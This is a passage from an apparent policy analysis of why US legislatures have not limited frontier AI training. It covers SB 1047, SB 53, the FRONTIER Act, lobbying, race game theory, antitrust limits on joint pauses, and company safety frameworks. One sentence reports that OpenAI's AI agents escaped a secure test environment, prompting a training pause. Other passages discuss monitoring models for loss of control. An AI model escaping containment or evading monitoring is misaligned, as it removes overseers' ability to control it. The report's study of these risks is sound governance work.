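Koonin argues that legislatures have not limited training because AI does too much good. Nuclear restraint meant giving up a weapon, whereas restraint on AI would mean giving up better cancer diagnosis, faster drug development and higher crop yields. People in medicine and farming would therefore join the industry in opposing it. But a cap on training would not take away any model that people already use. An oncologist would lose only the improvements that larger runs might have brought, and people seldom organise to defend benefits they haven't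 had yet.

Others blame the industry's influence over politicians. Thomas Massie, an outgoing Republican congressman, complained that technology executives write their own rules and fund the politicians who pass them. "I don't think Congress will ever bite the hand that feeds it," Massie wrote, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026).

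These explanations predict different things. If Koonin is right, hospitals, farmers and other users should oppose a bill limiting training. If industry influence matters most, opposition should come mainly from developers and investors, and lawmakers should drop the provisions they oppose. If the Collingridge dilemma explains the inaction, lawmakers should hesitate even without pressure, because they lack evidence of harm.

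### California's SB 1047

The best test so far is SB 1047, which California state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train, along with expensive modified versions of them. It would have imposed duties on developers before a training run began, but no ceiling on training. A developer would have had to write a safety protocol, be able to shut the model down completely, and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on infrastructure that caused $500 million in damage.

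Starting in 2026, developers would have needed an independent audit every year. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have had to check who their customers were, and the attorney general could have sued violators.

The state Senate first passed the bill by 32 votes to 1. Wiener then weakened it in response to industry advice, removing a proposed regulatory division and criminal penalties for perjury. The Assembly passed the amended version 48–16 on 28 August, and the Senate agreed 30–9 the next day. Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Overriding the veto would have required two-thirds of each chamber, or 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate, so the Assembly's majority was six votes short.

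Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, as did several trade associations and the investment firms Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator. The AI researcher Fei-Fei Li and several Californian Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, also opposed it. Supporters included Elon Musk, the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

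Some opponents had called the bill a scheme by the biggest AI companies to burden smaller rivals. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* points out that three of those companies then publicly opposed it.

Google spent $10 million in 2024 to defeat AI regulations and a bill to fund journalism, according to Route Fifty (2026). CalMatters (2025) found that Google spent more on state lobbying that year than in the previous 20 years combined. The amount it spent on SB 1047 is unknown because its third-quarter disclosure covers more than 30 bills without a breakdown, LAist reported. Google also gave $107,500 to 39 sitting legislators and the lieutenant governor on 13 September, but both chambers had already voted on SB 1047, so the donations can't have bought those votes.

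The opposition to SB 1047 fits the industry explanation better than Koonin's. KQED's *How California Lawmakers' AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct* reports that nearly 100 companies from a wide range of industries, including the insurer Blue Shield of California and the drug maker Pfizer, opposed a bill from the same session against discrimination by AI systems. SB 1047, which regulated training, attracted no such coalition. Businesses that benefit from AI mostly left opposing it to the companies that train the models, though an actual cap on training might have worried these businesses more.

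Newsom (2024) gave other reasons in *SB 1047 Veto Message*. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He said this could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill's strict standards applied to even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone was using it in a high-risk setting. Newsom wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do. But he said that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and rejected the claim that there was no problem to solve.

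Governor Newsom's remark, when he vetoed SB 1047, that AI was "a technology still in its infancy" is consistent with the Collingridge dilemma. His objection to size thresholds is less convincing, because a year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same compute threshold. He may have found a crude threshold easier to accept in a law that demands less. If so, he vetoed SB 1047 more because of what it required of developers than because of which developers it covered.

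### What the narrower law left out

SB 53 does not require developers to be able to shut down their models or to undergo outside audits, and it places no obligations on companies that rent out computing power, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. It also lacks SB 1047's general duty to take reasonable care against critical harms. Legislators added an audit requirement in July 2025 but removed it before the final version.

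New York's legislators also dropped mandatory audits from the RAISE Act after strong opposition. Illinois kept them in its law, SB 315, so company opposition doesn't always succeed. CSIS found that the strictest state bills failed, while the more modest ones that passed mostly required what companies were already doing.

This is strong evidence that industry resistance shapes the details, though it doesn't show that companies can block every law. Legislators may also have preferred rules they knew could work. Either way, developers have accepted the duties that leave training decisions to them.

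### The fight over state laws

In Washington, much of the argument has been about preemption, or whether federal law should override state law. In 2025 the House of Representatives included a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it.

President Trump's executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined possible limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" AI laws. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, and SB 53 took effect the following month.

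In a legislative framework published in March 2026, the White House asked Congress to preempt burdensome state rules. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety, but could no longer regulate AI development. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the White House argued that development is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security.

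In the United States, only states have so far passed laws on frontier developers. If Congress barred states from regulating AI development without adopting a limit of its own, it would block the only legislatures that have acted. The argument for a single national rule still has some force, because such a rule is easier to follow and harder to escape.

The first bipartisan attempt at a bargain was the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June that the draft would have combined new federal rules with a three-year bar on state laws about AI development. It would have displaced laws including California's AB 2013, on training data, according to an explanation from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026).

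The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that industry, civil society and labour groups all objected to the bill. Legal analysts at LawAI called it the best federal attempt so far but said Congress should not pass it in that form. They wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

### A power to suspend training

The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft, would still bar new state duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. Its sponsors aimed it at the California, New York and Illinois laws. The bill would not expressly bar a state cap on training compute, though a court might still find that such a cap conflicted with the federal system.

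The bill also contains the power that was missing in the Northfell example. Under the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development of a frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The process would work like this:

1. On a preliminary finding, the Secretary could issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent.
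2. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days. Renewing it would take a fresh finding.
3. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

A company that disobeyed an order could owe up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violations would also be crimes. Northfell's run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP would cost about $2.8 million a day in chip rental if it took 100 days, so ignoring an order would be far more expensive than obeying it.

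This emergency power would be much narrower than a cap. The Secretary would need evidence that a particular model was dangerous, and could not stop a run just because it was large. The bill would not cover training below 10^26 FLOP. It would also prevent federal officials from using other powers, such as export controls, to restrict a frontier model on the same grounds.

Even so, the bill had cosponsors from both parties. One of them, the California Democrat Scott Peters, had opposed SB 1047 two years earlier, so a legislator can evidently oppose a state bill on frontier AI and still support federal control.

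The main proposals had made little progress by early December.

| Proposal | What it would do | Where it stood |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Federal AI rules and a three-year bar on state laws about AI development | A draft; part of it became the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act | Safety frameworks, audits and emergency suspension of development | Introduced in July and sent to two House committees |
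| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Energy Department tests of advanced AI, including for loss of control | No Senate vote, despite its sponsors' push in September |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Shutdown capability and federal shutdown orders | Not passed |
| Thune–Klobuchar bill | Unclear; based on an earlier bill on AI innovation and accountability | Text still unreleased in mid-September |

In December, Newsweek described AI bills as still waiting in committee. Any that don't pass before the new Congress convenes in January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

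### September 2026

In September, current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned that their companies' products could threaten human existence. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, asked for a vote on their bill. In *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, Solender (2026) noted that the parties now cooperate most often during crises. But most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, and the House was about to leave for a six-week recess that would end after the election.

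House Speaker Mike Johnson said that companies could regulate themselves and slow down if they wanted to, but that "we cannot have a moratorium on the development of AI" because the United States would lose its edge over China. He also thought warnings of human extinction were overstated. President Trump called the issue a "hoax" and wrote that the government already had tremendous regulatory power over AI companies (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). However, the government had no clear power over training.

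Senate leaders were less dismissive. The majority leader, John Thune, was working on a bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, but wasn't sure it would gain support. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican, saw no proposal ready for a vote and cited other priorities. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, opposed preempting state laws if the federal standard was too weak. Sponsors therefore risked losing Republicans if they left preemption out of a bill, and Democrats who otherwise wanted safety rules if they included it.

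Industry influence only partly explains why legislatures have not limited training. Some company leaders were asking for regulation, and Trump mocked them for it. Johnson's main objection was competition with China; he relied less on uncertainty about harm or the benefits of AI in medicine and farming. Concern about China could lead a legislator to oppose a domestic cap even while believing that large training runs are dangerous.

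### What the midterms changed

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and will control them from January 2027. They can then choose committee chairs, hold hearings and decide which bills reach a vote, but Trump can veto any bill they pass. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, so supporters of a strict law would need many Republican votes. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) expects the threat of a veto to favour light regulation. Londono's employer, the libertarian Cato Institute, also prefers light regulation.

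It isn't clear that voters chose the new Congress because of AI. Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants a pause in advanced AI, called AI a major campaign issue all over the country, while *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) describes it as rarely the headline issue. In the days after the election, technology shares lost $2.5 trillion. Other worries may have contributed, but a fall that size shows why a technology is harder to control once it is established. A legislature now considering a training cap also has to weigh its effect on pensions and savings.

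New groups in Congress may at least help it prepare to legislate. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, wants a joint committee on AI safety modelled on the one that oversaw atomic energy from 1946. In the House, two Democrats and a Republican are starting a caucus on AI safety and innovation. One of its founders, George Whitesides, rejects the idea that the only options are doing nothing and banning AI, so the caucus is more likely to support tests and safeguards than a moratorium.

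### Money

Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). This total is slightly less than the estimated cost of renting chips for one training run of 10^26 FLOP. Microsoft, Meta and Google spent the most on lobbying. A limit on training might cost these companies much more than lobbying does.

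However, the total covers all AI lobbying, including requests for government contracts and for stricter rules. Some of the largest increases came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Anthropic had supported SB 53.

Companies and investors also fund super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but can't donate directly to candidates. Leading the Future, which opposes strict state regulation, announced more than $100 million in commitments when it launched in August 2025. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. These early pledges don't show total spending on the midterms, but they suggest that opponents of strict rules started with much more money.

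### What the polls measure

Legislatures have not limited training even though the American public is wary of AI. In a Quinnipiac University poll that Newsweek reported, 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI and 74% said they didn't trust the leaders of AI companies. More than half expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives.

If voters decided the matter alone, Congress would probably have passed some kind of safety law by now. But the 91% figure is a poor measure of support for slowing training, because "guardrails" could mean parental controls on a chatbot, independent tests before release or a ceiling on compute. Someone who wants only the first can truthfully answer yes. Nearly everyone who wants training slowed presumably wants guardrails too, so the 91% is closer to an upper limit on support for a slowdown than to an estimate of it. Koonin also says that most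 public resistance in the United States concerns the energy AI needs and its use in areas such as hiring and policing.

Support for SB 1047 in polls varied greatly with the wording. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which favours regulation, described the bill as requiring safety tests and making developers liable for catastrophes if they hadn't taken precautions. About 70% of Californians supported it in late August 2024. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, told respondents it would create a new state agency and could cost small start-ups tens of millions of dollars in fines, and 28% supported it.

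The 2023 poll that Max Tegmark cited, in which two-thirds of Americans wanted some kind of pause, is more relevant to a training limit. Still, agreeing to a pause in a survey is easier than accepting its drawbacks. Pollsters would learn more by describing a specific limit and who would enforce it, then asking whether people would still want it if medical progress slowed or China carried on training.

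## Competition between companies and between states

Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium because he thought it would cost the United States its edge over China. AI companies give a similar reason for not slowing down on their own. Both are versions of one argument:

1. Whoever first builds much more capable AI gains a great deal from it, in profit or in power.
2. A developer that slows down alone gives up that gain.
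3. Its rivals will carry on at the same speed.
4. Dangerous AI is just as dangerous when a rival builds it.
5. Therefore a developer that slows down alone pays a high price and makes nobody safer.

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a petition urging Washington to support an international system for slowing AI development. They cited "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

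Even if the argument is sound, it only counts against restraint by one developer acting alone. A company can accept it and still ask for a law that slows every American company equally. States are in a harder position, because no world government can bind them all.

### Two games

Suppose Northfell has one equally capable rival, and each has to choose between slowing down and racing. In the tables below, Northfell's payoff comes first in each cell. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

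In this version, each company gains most by racing while the other slows:

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Northfell slows** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Northfell races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Northfell gets one point more by racing than by slowing, whatever its rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both race and get 2 points each, although each would have got 3 if both had slowed. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Proof that the rival has slowed doesn't solve the problem, because Northfell would still do better by racing. Enforcement would solve it, because if a regulator imposed a fine worth 1.5 points on any company that raced, each company would do better by slowing, whatever the other did.

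Now suppose that each company worries enough about the danger to prefer a joint slowdown to winning the race:

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Northfell slows** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Northfell races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

This is an assurance game. Northfell wants to slow if its rival slows and to race if its rival races, so the outcome depends on trust. If Northfell thinks the rival will slow with probability p, slowing is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2, so slowing is better when p is above two-thirds. Verification may be enough without fines, because a company that can see its rival slowing has no reason to race.

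### What race models add

Published models replace these invented payoffs with assumptions about how a race works. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so taking precautions makes a team less likely to win. The winner succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The teams also have a level of enmity, e, from 0 (they don't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

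If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each settles on

s = μ / (e × n)

or on full safety if this comes to more than 1. With μ = 1 and maximum enmity, two teams have a 50% chance of disaster and five teams have an 80% chance. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the risk completely. Real races are much messier, but it is plausible that more rivals and more hostility make a race more dangerous.

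The model's oddest result is that the risk rises from 50% to 67% if the two hostile teams know each other's capabilities, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. The teams choose their safety level only once and can't react to each other, which limits how much this result counts against verification.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed of development at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and if either firm's capabilities get ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. Racing is the only stable outcome when the danger is low, and holding back is the only one when it is high. At levels in between, either can be stable, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. The firms care only about their own profits, so selfish companies can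 sometimes hold back without a law.

Secrecy makes this harder. If firms can hide their newest models until release, one that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. Seeing quickly whether a rival has slowed down is therefore useful, though knowing how strong it is may be harmful. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing encourages secrecy and the least careful competitors may finish first.

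Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much one company's restraint would achieve. In the paper's scenario, three companies start with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and finish with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

| What the companies do | Time taken | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | 18 months | 75% |
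| One almost stops capability research | Differs between companies | 57% |
| All slow down, by at most a year | 30 months | 47% |
| All slow to the pace that is best for them jointly | 69 months | 6% |

When one company almost stops, its rivals cut the share of computing power they use for capability research from 50% to 35%. Total risk falls about a quarter as much as it would under a common rule. In this model, one company's restraint therefore makes people safer, but the company gives up a lot for a fairly small gain.

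These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. The 75% risk from racing comes from another group's scenario, and Gan set the strength of competition so that the companies would race at the assumed speed. If that risk is 25% instead, a common rule still cuts it to about 4%.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that people playing a simplified AI race responded to their opponent's last move and were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind. The players had far less to lose than a real company, but the result suggests that the trailing competitor is the most likely to undermine a slowdown.

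### Which game are the companies in?

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for companies to improve their models more slowly. He argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent the time on safety. Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

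The companies' endorsements of a joint slowdown don't show whether they are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. In both games, each company prefers a joint slowdown to a race, so each has a reason to endorse one. The games differ in what a company would do once its rivals had slowed, which nobody has yet been able to observe. Anthropic wrote in June that it expected to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so, which describes an assurance game, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma could easily write the same thing.

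The companies' actions around that time are mixed evidence. Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that OpenAI had just delayed its Astra model to strengthen its safeguards. Altman said the company now wrote safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough, before training runs that it expected to increase capability significantly. Later in September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time after its AI agents again escaped a secure test environment. Anthropic began working with embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing access similar to an employee's.

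On 29 September, the chipmaker Nvidia and five AI developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed a voluntary agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for four layers of safety controls and audits, but Gan points out that it has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that OpenAI launched a range of new products the same day. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had laid out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion. OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, though Altman had postponed its public offering until it could "make confident safety decisions".

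OpenAI's pauses show that a company will sometimes stop when its own systems go wrong, but none of these pauses committed OpenAI to staying slow while a rival pulled ahead.

Lawmakers should probably assume that companies face a prisoner's dilemma, and set penalties accordingly. If companies are actually in an assurance game, and would willingly slow down once they could check on each other, the penalties do little harm because few companies incur them. If lawmakers wrongly assume an assurance game and leave penalties out, the slowdown collapses as soon as someone cheats.

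VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits on the same day. A company in a prisoner's dilemma should want such rules, but these companies may also want to protect their market position from new competitors, as Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) suggests.

### The race to the top

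Amodei (2026) thinks competition can also make companies safer, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* calls this a "race to the top" that works partly through hiring. Suppose Anthropic adopts a responsible practice and a few job candidates choose the company because of it. Amodei asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down. Those companies don't want to keep losing recruits, so they take more interest in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes create similar pressure.

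In September, Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, and Altman said within a day that OpenAI would do the same, according to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. It isn't clear whether recruitment was a factor.

Amodei admits a tension in the strategy. A company has more influence over the others when it leads, but staying ahead also speeds up the whole field. Critics see the strategy as an excuse to keep racing. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, notes that each laboratory may believe it is more careful than its rivals and conclude that it should carry on. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without asking for anything in return, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*.

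The race to the top probably works best for practices that outsiders can see and that put a company at little disadvantage. If Northfell lets evaluators into its offices, a rival can do the same without falling far behind. If Northfell halves its training, the rival gains more by hiring Northfell's frustrated engineers than by halving its own. Many recruits want to work on the most capable models, and many customers want to use them.

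### Why rivals may not be allowed to agree

Companies that slow down together might also be breaking the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. But they treat a few kinds as illegal "per se", whatever the justification, and an agreement to limit output is a standard example. Felstead warns that a joint pause looks a lot like an agreement to limit output, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

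Safety might not be an acceptable defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". A court might be more sympathetic if the danger were a catastrophe that could kill people who had never bought the product, but companies cannot rely on that.

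The legal risk depends on how the pause is designed. Section 1 applies only to agreements, so a company can safely pause on its own. A formal pact is the riskiest design, and the verification and penalties that would make it work would also help prove that an agreement exists. Felstead thinks companies would face somewhat less risk if each signed a separate contract with the same auditor, who would test their models and decide when to trigger a pause.

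The first lawsuit came within a week of Amodei's September essay. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, four subscribers to AI services allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI illegally agreed to slow down. They want triple damages and an injunction. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that their complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. The plaintiffs treat the essay as an offer and the rivals' replies as acceptance. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need an antitrust waiver, which the plaintiffs cite as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating.

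The plaintiffs accept that each company is free to slow down on its own. Their case may well fail, since Musk's post "Dario is right" does not commit SpaceXAI to any specific action. But a company's lawyers could reasonably advise it to avoid years of litigation.

Government permission could take several forms:

- The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could publish guidance on when they would judge a pause under the rule of reason. This would reassure companies, but it wouldn't bind state attorneys general or prevent private lawsuits.
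- Congress could pass a narrow exemption that let companies discuss a slowdown and check on each other.
- Congress could require companies to slow down. The antitrust problem would then largely disappear, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy.

An antitrust exemption might be enough in an assurance game, where each company would slow down if it were confident the others would too, because the companies could arrange the checks they need. In a prisoner's dilemma, they could hold the same talks and still keep racing, so only a legal requirement to slow down would work. An American exemption also would not apply in Europe, where the European Commission has not granted individual exemptions since 2004.

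Some people doubt that companies need an exemption at all. Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman* that Altman said OpenAI would start without waiting for an exemption or legislation. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". Suspicion is reasonable, because rivals who may lawfully discuss how fast to release products could also use the meetings to discuss prices. An exemption would at least need to exclude such topics and give the government a record of what the companies said.

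### Would a US limit hand the lead to China?

A US law could stop American companies from racing each other, but it would not bind Chinese companies. A treaty could cover both countries, but Koonin expects states to abandon it once it worked against their interests, which he calls the self-interest problem. AI's value in intelligence, cyber operations and logistics would add to the temptation to leave.

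Koonin compares this with climate change, where decades of agreements have achieved far less than they promised. Koonin thinks AI might be worse because outsiders could see whether democracies were complying but could not check on authoritarian states, so a treaty would restrain the wrong side. Sacks has similarly argued that requiring approval for new models would "handicap the U.S. relative to China", according to Fortune (2026).

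The climate comparison is weaker than it looks, because a country that burns coal spreads the damage over the whole world, whereas a country that loses control of its AI is likely to be among the first to suffer. If Chinese and American leaders take the risk of losing control seriously, they may be in an assurance game. If they see AI mainly as a weapon, they are closer to a prisoner's dilemma, and Koonin's pessimism is easier to justify.

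China has also been willing to restrain its technology companies. Its officials already test chatbots before release, and Just Security describes a campaign against big technology companies from 2020 to 2023 that cut their market value by trillions of dollars. But that campaign strengthened the government relative to its own companies, while a limit on training might weaken China relative to the United States. The government could therefore be much less willing to accept one.

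The cost of a one-sided US limit depends partly on the size of the American lead. In late 2026, the best Chinese models were some months behind the best American ones, and Axios described open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, as closing the gap. Suppose that the lead is G months of normal progress. If American progress slows to a fraction r of its normal pace and Chinese progress continues at a fraction q, China catches up after

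t = G / (q − r)

months, as long as q is larger than r. With a six-month lead, the United States at half speed and China at full speed, this takes a year. By then the United States has delayed its own progress by six months, which is exactly the lead it started with. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, and a one-sided limit couldn't provide that without giving up the lead.

However, Chinese progress might also slow. Developers who are behind can copy published methods and train on the outputs of stronger models, so slower American progress would leave them less to copy. Chinese developers also need advanced chips, but the US government restricts sales of these to China, and a few American companies own most of the world's AI computing power. If these factors cut Chinese progress to three-quarters of its normal pace, catching up would take two years, and the United States could delay its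 own progress by a year before losing the lead.

The three-quarters figure is only a guess, and China's dependence on American chips could shrink as it builds more of its own. But copying helps a developer much more with catching up than with pulling ahead, so it would be easier for China to match the United States than to overtake it.

The United States would therefore probably lose its lead if it kept a strict limit for years and China didn't join. A limit of a few months would be much less risky, especially if the export controls on chips stayed in place and the limit expired automatically unless China accepted a similar one. According to Fortune (2026), some experts want the two countries to go further and agree on limits that each could verify, much as in nuclear arms control.

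## What companies have promised and how their safety rules work

No law in force sets a point at which a frontier developer must stop a training run, so the closest thing to a limit is the rules that companies have adopted voluntarily. A company can write its own rules, make a joint promise with its competitors, or invite outsiders to check on it. Its own rules are usually the most detailed, but it can change them without anyone else's agreement. Joint promises tend to be vaguer because every signatory has to accept the wording. Outside checks give outsiders some information about the company, on terms that the company sets.

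### How a frontier safety framework works

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, these frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

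Suppose that Northfell writes a framework for biological weapons. It would typically have six steps:

1. Name a dangerous capability. Northfell picks the ability to help people with little training make a known pathogen.
2. Set a threshold. Northfell will add safeguards if a model raises novices' chance of completing a simulated version of the work by 25 percentage points or more.
3. Test for it. Northfell recruits 100 novices, gives half of them the model and compares the results.
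4. Apply safeguards. If the model crosses the threshold, Northfell adds filters that block dangerous questions and tightens security around the weights.
5. Decide. Somebody senior judges whether the safeguards are good enough to release the model or to go on training it.
6. Publish. Northfell reports what it found, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

The test may not give a clear answer. Suppose that 5 of the 50 novices without the model succeed, and 15 of the 50 with it. The measured increase is 20 points, which is below the threshold. But with so few people, the usual 95% margin of error is about 15 points either way. The true increase could plausibly be anything from 5 to 35 points, so Northfell can't rule out that the model crosses the threshold.

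Companies have sometimes treated a result like this as if the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic did so in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards as a precaution. OpenAI reasoned similarly about Astra, then an upcoming model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the highest cyber level in its framework. Under this cautious approach, a company can treat a threshold as reached without anyone having demonstrated the dangerous capability.

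Timing the tests is also difficult, because a model can become dangerous partway through training. Anthropic's first policy required tests every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that counts better training methods as well as extra operations. Northfell's run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP would use about 32 times the compute of its existing model. If its methods had also become six times more efficient, effective compute would rise about 190-fold. Northfell would then have to test the unfinished model when its effective compute reached 4, 16 and 64 times that of the existing model, as well as every three months.

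Companies also need different safeguards at different times. Filters and limits on who may use a model guard against misuse, so a company needs them only when it gives people access. It needs security against theft as soon as the model's weights are worth stealing. To guard against a model acting against its developer's wishes, the company needs to monitor the model whenever it runs, including inside the company. A framework that applies only at release therefore doesn't address the risks of theft and loss of control during development.

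### Three frameworks compared

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has the simplest structure. The April 2025 version covers "severe harm", defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains the two levels of capability in each area. A model at the High level could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and one at the Critical level could introduce new ones.

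In the self-improvement category, for instance, a model is High if it helps OpenAI's researchers about as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, and Critical if it can fully automate AI research. High capability requires safeguards before release, and Critical capability also requires them during development.

Google DeepMind sets "critical capability levels" for areas such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI research. Its tests are meant to give a warning before a model reaches one of these levels. The third version of its framework, from September 2025, added harmful manipulation, which covers models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations.

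Anthropic used to have a similar scale of AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. Since February 2026, its policy has centred on risk reports, which assess the dangers of its models as a whole every three to six months. The company also has a "frontier safety roadmap" of nonbinding goals, on which it publicly grades itself.

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Google DeepMind, version 3 (September 2025) |
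|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers action | Findings in regular risk reports | High or Critical capability in a tracked area | A model nearing a critical capability level |
| Training or release | Both, but a delay to training depends partly on competitors | High: release and some internal use. Critical: training too | Mainly release, and large internal use of models that can speed up AI research |
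| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Management, advised by an internal safety group | Internal councils |
| Who can waive or change the rules | The board can amend the policy, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Management can relax safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without them | No separate waiver, but the councils judge what is adequate and Google can revise the framework |

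OpenAI says it will use its waiver only if it confirms that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledges that it is relaxing its safeguards, and judges that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would make these judgements itself.

A company also decides which dangers to leave out of its safety framework. OpenAI's first framework tracked persuasion as a risk, with a Critical level for a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. The 2025 version dropped persuasion, which OpenAI now handles through other policies, such as restrictions on political campaigning. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found the company's reasons unconvincing, though he accepted that many aspects of persuasion are best addressed by society as a whole.

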